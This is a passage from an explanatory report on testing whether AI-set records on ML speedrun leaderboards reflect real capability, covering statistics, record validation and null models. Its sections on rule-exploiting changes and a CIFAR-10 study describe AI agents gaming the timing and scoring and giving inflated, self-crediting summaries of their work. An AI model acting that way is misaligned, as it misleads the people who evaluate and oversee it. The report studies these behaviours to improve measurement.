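# Testing whether AI-set records on research speedrun leaderboards show a real gain in capability

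## Research speedruns, their records and the claims made about them

A research speedrun is a public contest to train a machine-learning model to a fixed quality using the least time, the fewest training steps or the least computing power. Organisers publish the target and the rules, entrants publish their code, and a table lists the records, which are the accepted results that beat all earlier ones. The name comes from video gaming, where players compete to finish a game as fast as possible.

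People set all the early records, but AI systems have set some since late 2025. Forecasters watch these results because the work resembles, on a small scale, much of what researchers at AI companies do, which is to think of a change to the training method, run it, and keep it if it helps. If AI systems are getting better at that work, a dated leaderboard is one of the few public places where the improvement could show up. But a record set by an AI system could have several quite different explanations, including one in which AI systems have not improved at all.

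### The NanoGPT speedrun and its tracks

The best documented of these contests is the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as training a neural network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips. Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it, averaged over about 10.5 million tokens. At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly one in 27, as a geometric mean. The target matches the loss of a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that the programmer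 Andrej Karpathy published in May 2024. Karpathy's version trained in 45 minutes.

Entrants must follow three rules. First, they may not alter the stream of training or validation text, though they may change how much of it the model reads at once. Second, the average loss over repeated runs must be 3.28 or lower, with enough logged runs to make that result statistically sound. A change that only speeds up the software, without changing the learning method, is exempt from this requirement. Third, entrants may not switch on extra compiler settings, which save a few seconds of training but make preparation very long. "Anything and everything" else is allowed, and the people behind the records of September and October 2026 made full use of this freedom.

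Entrants start from the previous record's code because it is public and already fast, though no written rule requires this. They therefore inherit its mistakes as well as its improvements. In a typical submission from January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) cut the record time by 5.6 seconds. About 5.1 of those seconds came from a new component that gives the model information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the other half-second came from fixing a bug introduced by an earlier record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns this sequence of records into 19 tests. In each one, an AI agent receives the script of one record, sometimes with hints, and has to reproduce the next improvement.

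The contest has more than one track. On the wall-clock track, the score is the number of seconds training takes on the eight chips, and entrants may change nearly everything in the program, including the model's architecture, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments), the numerical precision and the low-level routines that run on the chips. Gains therefore come from both better learning methods and better engineering. For the summer and autumn of 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten changes to the learning method, worth about 19 seconds by rough estimate, and six pieces of engineering, worth about 9. Some records need no research idea. In July 2025, upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software library for this work, cut the time from 178 seconds to just under 174 and became record 25.

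The optimizer track holds the model, the data and the batch size constant, and scores entries by the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. An optimizer is the procedure that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its internal numbers, and a step is one such adjustment. Entrants may change the optimizer, the starting values and settings such as the learning rate and its schedule, according to *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect's account of its own attempts on this track. Because runs aren't timed, faster chip routines don't improve the score, and an optimizer that needs twice the computing for each step isn't penalized. A record on this track is therefore clearer evidence of a new idea about learning than a timed record, but weaker evidence that anyone can now train a model sooner.

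(There is also a track for a model about three times as large, with a target of 2.92. It has drawn fewer entries.)

### From 45 minutes to under 40 seconds

Progress was fastest at the start. Better settings cut the time to 31.4 minutes in June 2024, and in October Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein cut it to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new optimizer that has stayed in the code since. The record was down to 3.57 minutes by 17 December and fell just below three minutes in January 2025. Later improvements were smaller, and it took twenty more records to reach 2.35 minutes in late October 2025.

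*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) has the fullest list of the later times, covering every record from January 2025 onwards. The time dropped below 90 seconds in spring 2026 and below 40 by September. The list ends with Brunborg's own result of 6.7 seconds, from 28 October 2026. Brunborg says there were nearly 100 records up to the 39.9-second one.

Log gain, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old record to the new one, is a better measure of progress here than seconds saved, because five seconds is negligible in a 45-minute run but an eighth of a 40-second run. A cut from 100 seconds to 90 and a cut from 50 to 45 have the same log gain, about 0.105, and the log gains of successive records add up to the log gain for the whole period. The total from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds is about 4.2, of which 2.5 had come by the middle of December 2024. By this measure, about 60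 percent of the progress took place in the first seven months.

Other contests follow the same pattern. In Karpathy's later project, nanochat, contestants try to beat GPT-2's score on a combination of 22 evaluations in the least time. In January 2026 Karpathy reported doing this in 3.04 hours for about $73 on eight H100s, compared with seven days and about $43,000 for the original GPT-2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The CIFAR-10 speedrun is a race to train a classifier for small images, and many of Muon's design choices came out of it.

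These links between contests help show whether speedruns are useful to forecasters, because a trick that works only on one small model would be weak evidence about AI research in general. Karpathy credits many of nanochat's improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that simply enlarging the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's baseline had cost $576. Jordan also concedes there that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to carry over to larger models. Some of the work therefore transfers, but the leaderboard doesn't show which part.

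### Who made the record

Claims about AI and speedruns often misattribute records, so it helps to distinguish three levels of AI involvement. In a human record, people had the ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments without AI tools. In an AI-assisted record, a person used AI tools but chose the direction. In an autonomous record, an AI system came up with the ideas and the experiments, with no human direction during the run.

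The official table has a column for contributors, which mostly lists the online handles of individuals. For record 32, in September 2025, it names a person together with Hiverge, a company that builds AI systems for improving code. Each row shows who submitted the result and who gets the credit, with a short description of the change and usually links to the logs and code. It doesn't show whether the contributor wrote the code or asked a coding assistant for it, who picked the idea, how many variants failed first, or what the work cost. An AI system could therefore have done nearly everything for a record listed under one person's handle, and a company's engineers could have chosen every experiment for a record listed under its name.

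Better documentation does not always settle the grade. During two weeks of running AI agents on the optimizer track, Prime Intellect counted about 100 human interventions. Most were people checking what an agent was doing, but some were restarts or corrections when an agent broke the rules or stuck to one method for too long. One intervention that the company said "mattered a lot" was a reminder that the goal was to keep improving on each new record. Results from those runs are not strictly autonomous, but they are also far from those of a person using an assistant. It is probably best to record the number and kind of interventions next to the result, and to treat the three grades as ranges on a scale. If there is only a credit line, the grade should be recorded as "unknown".

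### Four claims in place of one

Announcements of AI records tend to be brief. Wang (2026), for instance, praised an entry by the company Recursive in June 2026 as "AI-for-AI work" that improved the wall-clock record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. It is a short step from there to "AI has overtaken humans", a sentence that could mean at least four things:

- An AI entry holds the record (the record claim).
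- AI entries gain more per attempt than human entries do (the per-attempt claim). An attempt is one candidate change that somebody tries and scores, whether or not they submit it.
- AI entries gain more per dollar (the per-dollar claim), counting computing, fees for the AI models and people's working time.
- The whole field has moved faster since AI entrants arrived (the pace claim).

A hypothetical leaderboard shows how much a record and the claims made about it can differ. In January, the record is 110 seconds and only people compete. An AI system enters in July, and about half of the people lose interest and leave.

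| | People, January–June | People, July–December | AI system, July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Change in the record | 110 s to 100 s | 100 s to 95 s | 95 s to 92 s |
| Seconds gained per attempt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Seconds gained per $1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The AI system holds the record in December, so the record claim is true. The per-attempt claim is false, because the people gained about 17 times as much from each attempt. The per-dollar claim is also false. An attempt costs $40 for the AI system and $200 for the people, but the people still gained a little over three times as much per dollar. The pace claim is false too, because the field took 10 seconds off the record in the first half of the year and 8 in the second. Log gains, which correct for the lower starting point, also fell, from 0.095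 to 0.083. The AI system took the record by making ten times as many attempts as the people who stayed.

The AI system arguably had the harder job, because it started from 95 seconds, when the easier improvements were gone. This is a reason to prefer experiments in which people and AI systems start from the same code. It doesn't make the record claim good evidence, though, because the leaderboard alone doesn't show how many attempts each result took.

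The per-attempt claim can also be true when the record claim is false. If the AI system had made only ten attempts, each twice as productive as a person's, it would have gained one second in total and might never have reached the top of the leaderboard.

Of the four claims, the record claim is the easiest to check and the least informative. It still needs checking, because the 77.34 seconds in Wang's post is missing from Brunborg's list of record times, which goes directly from 79.2 to 76.26. A record claim can also go out of date within weeks. In May 2026 Prime Intellect reported that an AI agent held the best result on the optimizer track, with 2,930 steps against 2,990 for the best human entry. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 153 later agent runs, reports a human record of 2,600 steps and a best agent run of 2,726.

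Because everyone builds on the last record, a very small improvement may be enough to take it. The entry that followed ClassicLarry's in January 2026 took the record by reducing the time from 99.3 seconds to 99.0. On a log scale, that was less than a thousandth of the total speedup since Karpathy's 45-minute time.

The per-attempt and per-dollar claims matter more to a forecaster, but testing them requires data that leaderboards do not collect, most importantly the number of failed attempts. The same data would let researchers detect a capability shift, meaning that an AI system achieves more per attempt or per dollar, rather than that its owners make more attempts or spend more. To do so, they would compare this year's system with last year's in the same units and from the same starting code.

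The claim that progress sped up after an AI system arrived can be checked with only the dated table of records, which is public for the NanoGPT speedrun. But a speedup wouldn't show that the AI system caused it, since the cause might instead be new human entrants or a better software library.

### Null models, p-values and likelihood ratios

Luck can make any of the four claims look true for a while. Researchers can allow for this by first building a null model, a statistical description of the records to expect if no capability shift took place. The model may include a growing number of attempts or ordinary variation from month to month, but it assumes no rise in ability.

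A p-value is the probability, if a null model is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The NanoGPT rules already use p-values because the same code trained twice gives slightly different losses. A method whose true average loss is slightly above the 3.28 limit can therefore fall below it by chance. Entrants must log enough runs to reach p < 0.01, which means that if the true average were no better than 3.28, runs as good as theirs would occur less than 1% of the time.

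The same reasoning applies to the number of records. Suppose a leaderboard has averaged two records a month, and five arrive in the month after the first AI entrant. In the simplest null model, records arrive independently at a steady average rate, so the number per month follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of two, the probability of five or more in a month is 0.053.

The 5 percent figure was calculated on the assumption that nothing had changed, so it cannot also be the probability that nothing changed, although it is often misread that way. The calculation also did not consider any other explanation, and five records might be nearly as unlikely if something had changed.

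A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the rate doubled to four records a month, the probability of exactly five records is 0.156, compared with 0.036 at the old rate, so the data are 4.3 times as probable if the rate doubled. Multiplying the prior odds of a doubling by this ratio gives the updated odds. A forecaster who had put the chance of a doubling at one in five, with no change as the only other possibility, would move from odds of 1 to 4 to slightly better than even, or a probability of about 52 percent. Another who accepted the same ratio but had started at one in a hundred would end at about 4 percent.

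Both measures depend on the null model, and a steady rate is a poor one for this contest. From February to October 2025 the table in *Modded-NanoGPT* gained 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 1, 11 and 2 records, month by month. At a steady rate with the same average, a given month would bring eleven or more records about twice in 100,000 cases. A forecaster who trusted the steady-rate model would have announced a break in September 2025. Yet ten of the eleven September records credit only individuals, and six of the eleven credit the same one. A single contributor with time to spare is enough to produce a burst. (AI tools may have helped that contributor along, which the credit lines cannot settle.)

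The evidence for a faster rate is much weaker if the null model allows for bursts. A simple choice is the geometric distribution, which makes both empty and crowded months more likely for the same average. With an average of two records a month, the probability of five or more rises from 0.053 to 0.13. If bursts are allowed under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio in favour of a doubled rate falls from 4.3 to 1.5, and the forecaster who began at one in five ends at about 27 percent.

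## Checking that a record is valid and really faster

Counting records makes sense only if each record is valid, and some aren't. A forecaster can check, in order, whether a new run reaches the target, improves on the last record, and follows the rules. The target comes first because anyone can save time by stopping a run before it gets there.

### Why two runs of the same code differ

Training starts from random values, which the program generates from a number called the seed. A different seed gives different starting values, so the finished model has a slightly different loss. Even with the same seed, the chips may add rounded numbers in a different order from run to run. This slightly changes the sums, and the differences grow during training. Training time also varies, mainly with the machine, its temperature and its power limits.

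A submission to the wall-clock track in May 2026 shows the size of these differences. djdumpling, a Yale student working with two classmates, ran the existing record's code ten times on eight H200 chips, a newer model than the contest's H100. The average loss was 3.27941, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single run from the average) of 0.00145. The average time was 80.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 seconds. Times varied far more between machines than between runs. The record's official time was about 81.8 seconds, but the same code took 85.9 seconds on eight rented H100s. The students claimed an improvement of 0.6 seconds, which is too small to detect by comparing times from different machines.

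### Reaching the target and beating the record

A run can reach the target without being an improvement, so validity and improvement need separate tests. In June 2026 the optimizer track gained a record of 2,925 steps, and the maintainer gave two p-values for it. The p-value for validity was 0.000023, meaning that if the method's true average loss were no better than 3.28, runs this good would turn up about once in 43,000 tries. The p-value for improvement was 0.168, meaning that if the method were no better than its predecessor, a result this good would turn up about one time in six. The record was therefore almost certainly valid, but the evidence that it was an advance was weak.

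Both can be true because the rules require only the first test. An entrant's run may have finished with some margin below 3.28, and nobody has to check how few steps the old method needed, so the old method might also have reached the target in 2,925 steps. Doubt about one record matters less over a longer run of records. The human record of 2,600 steps that Prime Intellect lists is another 325 steps lower, which is much harder to put down to luck.

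The Yale submission includes enough figures to work through both tests. In some layers, its new component, XSA (exclusive self-attention), removes a part of the output that repeats information the model already has about the current token. The model learns how much to remove. This lowered the loss enough for the students to shorten training by 30 steps. They ran three versions ten times each on the H200 machine, and the table gives averages with standard deviations.

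| Version | Steps | Seconds | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.400 ± 0.105 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Old record, 30 fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.760 ± 0.046 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| With XSA | 1,410 | 79.846 ± 0.206 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

A t-test checks whether the XSA version reaches the target by dividing its margin, 3.28 − 3.27865 = 0.00135, by the standard error, which is the uncertainty in the average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 0.00105/√10 = 0.00033. The resulting ratio, t, is 4.07. If the true average were exactly 3.28, the probability of getting a t at least this large from ten runs would be 0.0014. This is below the contest's limit of 0.01, so the submission passes.

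The test for speed compares two averages, so it has to include the uncertainty in both. The difference is 0.554 seconds and its standard error is √(0.105²/10 + 0.206²/10) = 0.073 seconds, which gives a t of 7.6 and a p-value of about two in a million, so the new code was faster on that machine. The old code with 30 fewer steps was even faster, but its average loss was 0.00316 above the limit, so its time doesn't count.

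A third comparison, between the losses of the two versions, is easy to confuse with these two. The XSA version's loss was 0.00076 lower than the old record's. djdumpling gives a p-value of 0.0014 for this difference, but that figure comes from the test against 3.28. For the difference between the versions, t is only 1.34 and the p-value is about 0.10. The record doesn't depend on this difference, because an equal loss in less time would have been enough. But the mislabeled p-value makes the evidence for better learning look much stronger than it is.

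The number of runs a test needs depends on the margin. With the XSA version's margin and scatter, seven runs would have been enough for p < 0.01, but half that margin would have required 17. If the true gap in loss between the two versions is 0.00076, showing that they differ would take about 32 runs of each.

A single run can be enough if the margin is large. *Leaderboard*, a page of rules for AI agents sharing a workspace on the optimizer track, accepts one run if its loss is below 3.275. If losses vary as much on that track as on the wall-clock track, 3.275 is more than three standard deviations below the target. The page's formula for several runs contains a misprint, but the required margin is presumably divided by the square root of the number of runs, so four runs would need to average 3.2775 or lower.

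### The best of many variants

These tests assume that the entrant tried one method and reported it. If an entrant tries hundreds and reports the best, that method's result is likely to reflect good luck as well as (or instead of) a good idea, and so to overstate the real gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

If an AI system tries 650 variants that are all exactly as good as the original code, the one with the best score will typically look about three standard errors better than it is. This assumes that the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. The probability that one variant's score is less than x standard errors too good is Φ(x), the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so the probability that all 650 are below x is Φ(x)^650. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.99893, which happens at x = 3.07. The average for the best score is slightly higher,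 at 3.1.

Picking the fastest of 650 variants can exaggerate its speed by as much as a record improves on the last one. If the system times each variant once and the runs scatter by 0.2 seconds, as the XSA runs did, the winner will look about 0.6 seconds faster than it is, which is as large as the entire XSA improvement. Timing each variant eight times reduces the error to a little over 0.2 seconds. A 1 percent significance test on each variant doesn't solve the problem either, because six or seven of the 650 would pass by luck.

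The figure of 650 comes from a real run. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment designed mainly to compare the costs of human and AI progress. Six AI models worked on the wall-clock track, starting from the code of record 78. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 and could test its own work as often as it liked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few settings. These variants are neither independent nor equally good, so three standard errors is only a rough guide to the bias here.

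METR checked for the bias by re-running every solution with claimed progress, and the top three for each $500 spent, at least 40 times. The original scores had shown progress by all six models. In the re-runs, the gains of the two oldest, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, vanished. The two newest kept some of theirs, about 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 1 percent for GPT-5.5. The gains that METR lists for the two newest models' individual changes, taken from scores during the runs, add up to roughly 2 and 1.7 percent, so their progress also shrank, although overlap between the changes may explain part of the difference.

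Fresh runs of the chosen variant give unbiased scores because, unlike the earlier runs, they played no part in the choice. An alternative is to divide the p-value threshold by the number of variants tried, which for 650 variants would mean requiring a p-value below 0.000015. That requires an honest count of attempts, which leaderboards don't collect.

### How official times carry forward

Because machines differ in speed, the NanoGPT contest calculates a new official record from the improvement over the old code. The entrant runs both the old record's code and the new code, and the maintainer checks the difference and subtracts it from the previous official time. In an example that METR gives, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant could only get the old code down to 86.74. The new code took 86.22 seconds, which was 0.52 seconds faster, so the official record became 85.58.

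This is fairer than comparing raw times, but an official time late in the series is the sum of many measured differences, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and each is about 0.07 seconds, as in the XSA comparison, they partly cancel, and the total error after 50 records is about half a second. That is small compared with the total improvement over those 50 records, but about as large as the improvement from a single late record.

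Errors that favour the entrant are more serious because they don't cancel. People submit when the measured difference looks good, so each record may overstate its gain through the winner's curse. An average overstatement of only 0.05 seconds would add up to 2.5 seconds after 50 records. The next entrant wouldn't notice, since they also measure only the difference from the code they inherit. A slow machine would add a second, smaller bias. The XSA change saved 0.685 seconds on the rented H100s, where the old code took 85.9 seconds. The same percentage of the official 81.8 seconds would be 0.65 seconds.

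Running the first and last versions of the code from a series of records side by side on one machine reveals any accumulated error. The versions in between don't need to be rerun.

Changes in the timing rules cause jumps in the table that don't reflect progress. *Modded-NanoGPT* lists three different times for record 21. The original was 2.933 minutes. Jordan then began timing ten previously untimed early steps, which added 0.85 seconds, and banned a compiler setting, which added about 3 more, bringing the time to 2.997 minutes. With a newer version of PyTorch, it was 3.014. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, therefore looks slower than record 21 when compared with the original time (a log gain of −0.019), but it is faster than the 3.014-minute re-timing (a log gain of +0.008).

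### Changes that exploit the rules

Some changes break no written rule but make a run faster only because the target loss is exactly 3.28. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to judge the changes made by its two best models. Opus 4.8 made training continue past the end of its schedule and stop as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 froze some layers of the model being trained once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Each change seemed to save about half a percent.

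The maintainer would reject both as brittle. A method that depends on the last thousandth of loss may fail when the next entrant changes something else, and it is of little use to anyone training a different model. The maintainer did think some of the underlying ideas were reasonable, such as freezing layers late in training. About 70 percent of the two models' ideas seemed acceptable, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Most were adjustments to settings, though the maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the model found by studying the timings in its own logs.

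METR had also seen agents cheat more directly in early versions of the experiment. In the final version, a protected program runs the clock, checks that the model is untrained at the start, and calculates the loss from the raw predictions that the agent's code must return. Otherwise, an agent could stop the clock itself, start with a trained model, or report a false loss.

A study from July 2026 found real progress and gaming in the same run. It used the CIFAR-10 speedrun, in which entrants train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) had described a method that was very fast at the time. Jordan's later code took 2.59 seconds, and Hiverge had since reduced the time to 1.98 seconds.

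The researchers gave three AI models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, five runs each. In each run, the model could use 100 million tokens and had tools for writing and running code, but no internet access. All three started from Hiverge's code. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve it, so the researchers restarted them from Jordan's slower version. They improved that version by about 23 percent, according to scores recorded during the runs, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the researchers had deliberately made too long.

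After a full audit, Fable's best solution took 1.828 seconds against 1.978 for Hiverge's code, an improvement of 7.6 percent. Fable's best run trained first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and finally on the full 32 by 32. Small images take less computing, and this saved more time than the few extra steps needed afterwards added. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of this technique. People had long used it on larger image collections, but it was absent from the public CIFAR-10 records.

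The scores from the runs themselves had shown an improvement of 22 percent. Much of the difference came from changes to what the clock measured, and Fable had found several:

- It prepared the training images before the clock started. Counted that way, the best solution would have taken 1.766 seconds.
- It looked for fast machines among those that the cloud service assigned, which could reduce the time further, to 1.726 seconds. The scoring program pooled the timings of identical files, so in one run Fable submitted copies that differed trivially, and each copy got a new chance at a fast machine. This is the winner's curse turned into a strategy.
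- It had the program wait for 60 untimed seconds before training, which let the chip cool and saved about 9 milliseconds.

The researchers noticed this by reading the code and logs after the runs. They then re-ran the solutions 200 times on many machines of one type and included each solution's preparation in its time. During the original runs, each solution had been timed only 4 to 16 times. The logs also helped the researchers work out when the gaming began. Fable would often finish what it called its work, receive an automatic message telling it to keep improving the score, and only then turn to the fast machines or the cooling trick. It used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, so it distinguished these gains from the others, but it apparently didn't regard the others as cheating.

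Fable's summaries were less reliable than its logs. In one run that made almost no real progress, it reported cutting the time from about 12 seconds to 1.88, when the true starting time was about 2.17 seconds. It also credited itself with features of the Hiverge code it had started from. Prime Intellect had a milder version of this problem on the optimizer track, where an AI agent assigned to monitor the others gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps and overlooked a statistically sound run at 2,949.

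### What two contests require as evidence

The NanoGPT contest asks entrants to prove that they reached the target. Parameter Golf, an eight-week contest that OpenAI ran in 2026, asked them to prove that they had beaten the record. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that fitted, together with its code, into 16 megabytes, and the lowest loss on held-out text won. A new record had to be at least 0.005 nats better than the old one, with p < 0.01. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one, as it is in the NanoGPT contest.)

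The margin strongly affects which advances count. In the XSA figures, dropping 30 steps from the old code raised the loss by 0.00375 and saved 1.64 seconds. At that rate, 0.005 nats corresponds to about 2.2 seconds on the NanoGPT code of May 2026. A comparable rule for NanoGPT would have excluded the XSA record and many other late ones. Without such a rule, NanoGPT's table is more complete but contains more records that might not be improvements, so a count of its records is a noisier measure of progress.

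Runpod, which supplied computing for Parameter Golf, advised entrants that three runs were typically enough to meet the competition's standard, which may be optimistic. *Record candidate* (simonbissonnette, 2026) reported three runs with an average loss 0.00762 nats below the record and a standard deviation of 0.00075. If the old record's average is taken as exact, a test for any improvement gives a p-value of 0.0016. But the rule requires an improvement of at least 0.005 nats, and the p-value for that is 0.013, just over the limit. The standard deviation is very uncertain with only three runs, so the t-test requires a much larger margin.

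Parameter Golf had the same exemption as NanoGPT for pure software speedups, on the theory that they can't affect the loss. The exemption has already failed in the NanoGPT contest. Records 22 to 25 all relied on it, but the holder of record 24 later ran the statistical tests anyway. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, records 23 and 24, and probably the other two, had an average loss of about 3.281, slightly above the limit. Jordan let them stand because the likely cause was a change Jordan had made to the numerical precision of one layer while re-timing record 21, and entrants could easily have undone it. That was fair to the contributors, but a forecaster who needs only valid runs should mark all four as doubtful.

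Parameter Golf had stronger checks after submission. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the company reproduced every result on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each had been a record at the time. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions, sometimes hundreds in a day, and most came from people who said they used AI coding agents. The organisers couldn't read them all, so they built an AI tool to flag suspicious ones for human review. When an entry that broke the rules got a very good score, other agents sometimes copied its idea and developed it further. Several entries with similar results are therefore not independent evidence that a method is valid.

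### What to ask for before counting a record

A forecaster should ask for:

- every run of the final code, including the bad ones, made after the entrant had stopped changing it;
- runs of the previous record's code on the same machine, preferably alternating with the new code so that a warming chip affects both;
- the number of variants the entrant tried or, failing that, a re-run by somebody who took no part in the search;
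- a list of what the program does before the clock starts and after it stops;
- the changed code itself, with a human reading of it, because descriptions can be wrong even when nobody is gaming the contest. In a review of the first 77 NanoGPT records, METR (2026) reports that the code had ignored one of its own settings for months before an AI system called Station discovered the bug.

Few records come with all of this. A forecaster can keep the others in the data by grading separately whether each one meets the target and whether it improves on the previous record. The 2,925-step record would then count as valid, with its improvement unproven. If several small records in a row have unproven improvements, it is better to run the first and last versions side by side and count only the total gain. At 80 seconds a run, ten runs of each version take less than half an hour of training, plus some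 minutes to compile the code.

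## What record statistics predict when ability does not change

Even if nobody gets better at a task, repeated attempts produce new records, because scores vary by luck and the best score so far can only improve. A forecaster needs to know how many records to expect if capability does not change. Statisticians have studied this question since the 1950s, mostly for weather and athletics. Their simplest model fails badly on the NanoGPT speedrun, but the reason it fails suggests better ones.

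### Independent attempts of equal quality

Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores, and no two scores are equal. The tenth attempt sets a record if it is the best of the first ten. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/10. By the same argument, attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n. Only the order of the scores matters, so the rule holds for any continuous distribution.

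The expected number of records in n attempts is the sum of each attempt's probability of setting a record, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, counting the first attempt as a record. For large n the sum is close to ln n + 0.577, so it grows very slowly. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* gives 5.19 records for 100 attempts, 7.49 for 1,000 and 14.39 for a million. For 10,000 attempts the sum is 9.79.

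Under this model, whether an attempt sets a record is also independent of which earlier attempts did. For example, whether the tenth attempt is the best of ten does not depend on the order of the first nine. The variance of the record count is therefore the sum of the variances for each attempt, which are 1/i − 1/i² for attempt i. For 1,000 attempts, the variance is 5.84 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so three to twelve records would be unremarkable. Further records soon become rare. After 1,000 attempts, another 1,000 have an even chance of producing at least one more record, because the best of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half.

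Monthly precipitation in Vancouver fits the model well. Glick counted record highs and lows over 65 years, reading each month's series forwards and backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77 records, close to the predicted 4.76.

For speedruns, the rule is most useful for reading an AI agent's own log. GPT-5.5 made about 650 variants in METR's experiment. If all of them had been equally good, about seven would still have set a new best score when the model tested them. For the roughly 10,000 runs that Prime Intellect's agents made on the optimizer track, the figure is 9.8. A chart of the best score would step down almost nine times after the first run and look like steady progress when there was none.

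Some athletic records may have been set without any change in ability. *Statistics of records* compares world records with what athletes of constant ability would achieve, and finds true improvement in only 20 to 50 percent of disciplines. It considers how much a record improved, because a new record alone is not evidence that athletes got better.

### The Foster–Stuart test

In 1954 F. G. Foster and A. Stuart used record counts to test whether attempts are of equal quality. They counted both new bests and new worsts, which are results worse than all earlier ones. Under the 1/n rule both are equally likely, so the difference between the counts, d, should be close to zero. The variance of d is 2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

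*A Generalized Version of Foster and Stuart's d-Statistic* (Tanil, 2019) applies the test to 100 years of rainfall in Los Angeles. There were eight record highs and five record lows, so d is 3. The standard deviation is 2.89 and the p-value is 0.19, so the test gives no evidence of a trend. For a log of 1,000 attempts by an AI agent, the standard deviation would be 3.60. If the log had 14 new bests and 4 new worsts after the first attempt, d would be 10 and the p-value about 0.004.

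Foster and Stuart also used the sum of the two counts. *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records* (Castillo-Mateo, 2021) explains that the difference is suited to detecting a trend in the level of the scores, and the sum to detecting a trend in their spread. An AI agent that starts taking bigger risks will produce more new bests and more new worsts, even if its average attempt is no better, so someone who counted only the bests could mistake the added risk-taking for a gain in skill.

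The Foster–Stuart test uses new worsts, which leaderboards don't publish, so it needs an entrant's full log. But anyone who has that log can use a stronger test, the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of observations. In Tanil's simulations of 50 normally distributed observations with a trend of 0.025 standard deviations per observation, the Mann–Kendall test detected the trend 78 percent of the time and the Foster–Stuart test about 20 percent.

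### Why the NanoGPT records don't fit

METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors on the wall-clock track from May 2024 to March 2026. If ability did not change, the expected number of records would reach 77 only after about 10^33 independent attempts (ln n ≈ 76.4). The model fails even without the AI entries. The first record that credits an AI system is number 32, and the 31 before it would take about 16 trillion attempts. At three minutes each, those attempts would take one eight-chip machine about 90 million years.

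The dates of the records lead to the same conclusion. *Records in a changing world* states that if independent attempts arrive at a steady rate, the previous record is equally likely to date from any point between the start of the contest and the latest record. In September 2025 the contest was about 16 months old, so a new record had roughly a 1 in 16 chance of replacing one less than a month old. Ten of that month's eleven records did so, which has a probability of about one in a hundred billion. September is not a fair sample, because it was the busiest month of that year up to October, but the choice of month could not explain a probability this small.

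A growing number of attempts would bring records closer together, but it can't plausibly explain the pace of these records if ability did not change. Under that assumption, each new record requires the total number of attempts to grow about 2.7-fold, so for the 46 records after number 31, the total would have had to grow by a factor of 10^20 in well under a year.

The model fails because entrants start from the last record's code, not from scratch as it assumes, so one entrant's success raises the starting point for everyone. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) traces how components spread through the first 92 records. The value embeddings introduced in record 14 reappear in seven later records, and the low-precision arithmetic of record 19 reappears in six, each time with a contributor who had no part in the original.

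Attempts that build on earlier ones produce far more records, even without any skill. Suppose each attempt makes a random change to the previous one, and the change is equally likely to help or hurt. This is a random walk, and *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) gives its expected number of records after n attempts as about √(4n/π). At that rate, 77 records would take about 4,700 attempts, instead of the 10^33 needed if attempts didn't build on each other. Real entrants have an advantage over this walk because they discard their failures, but also a disadvantage because most changes to well-tuned code are harmful.

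### A steady trend with noise

A simple way to improve the null model is to let attempts get better at a steady rate. Ballerini and Resnick studied this model in the 1980s. The score of attempt n is X_n = Y_n + cn, where higher scores are better, Y_n is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and c is the average improvement from one attempt to the next. They proved that if the distribution has a finite mean, the probability of a record levels off at a constant instead of falling towards zero.

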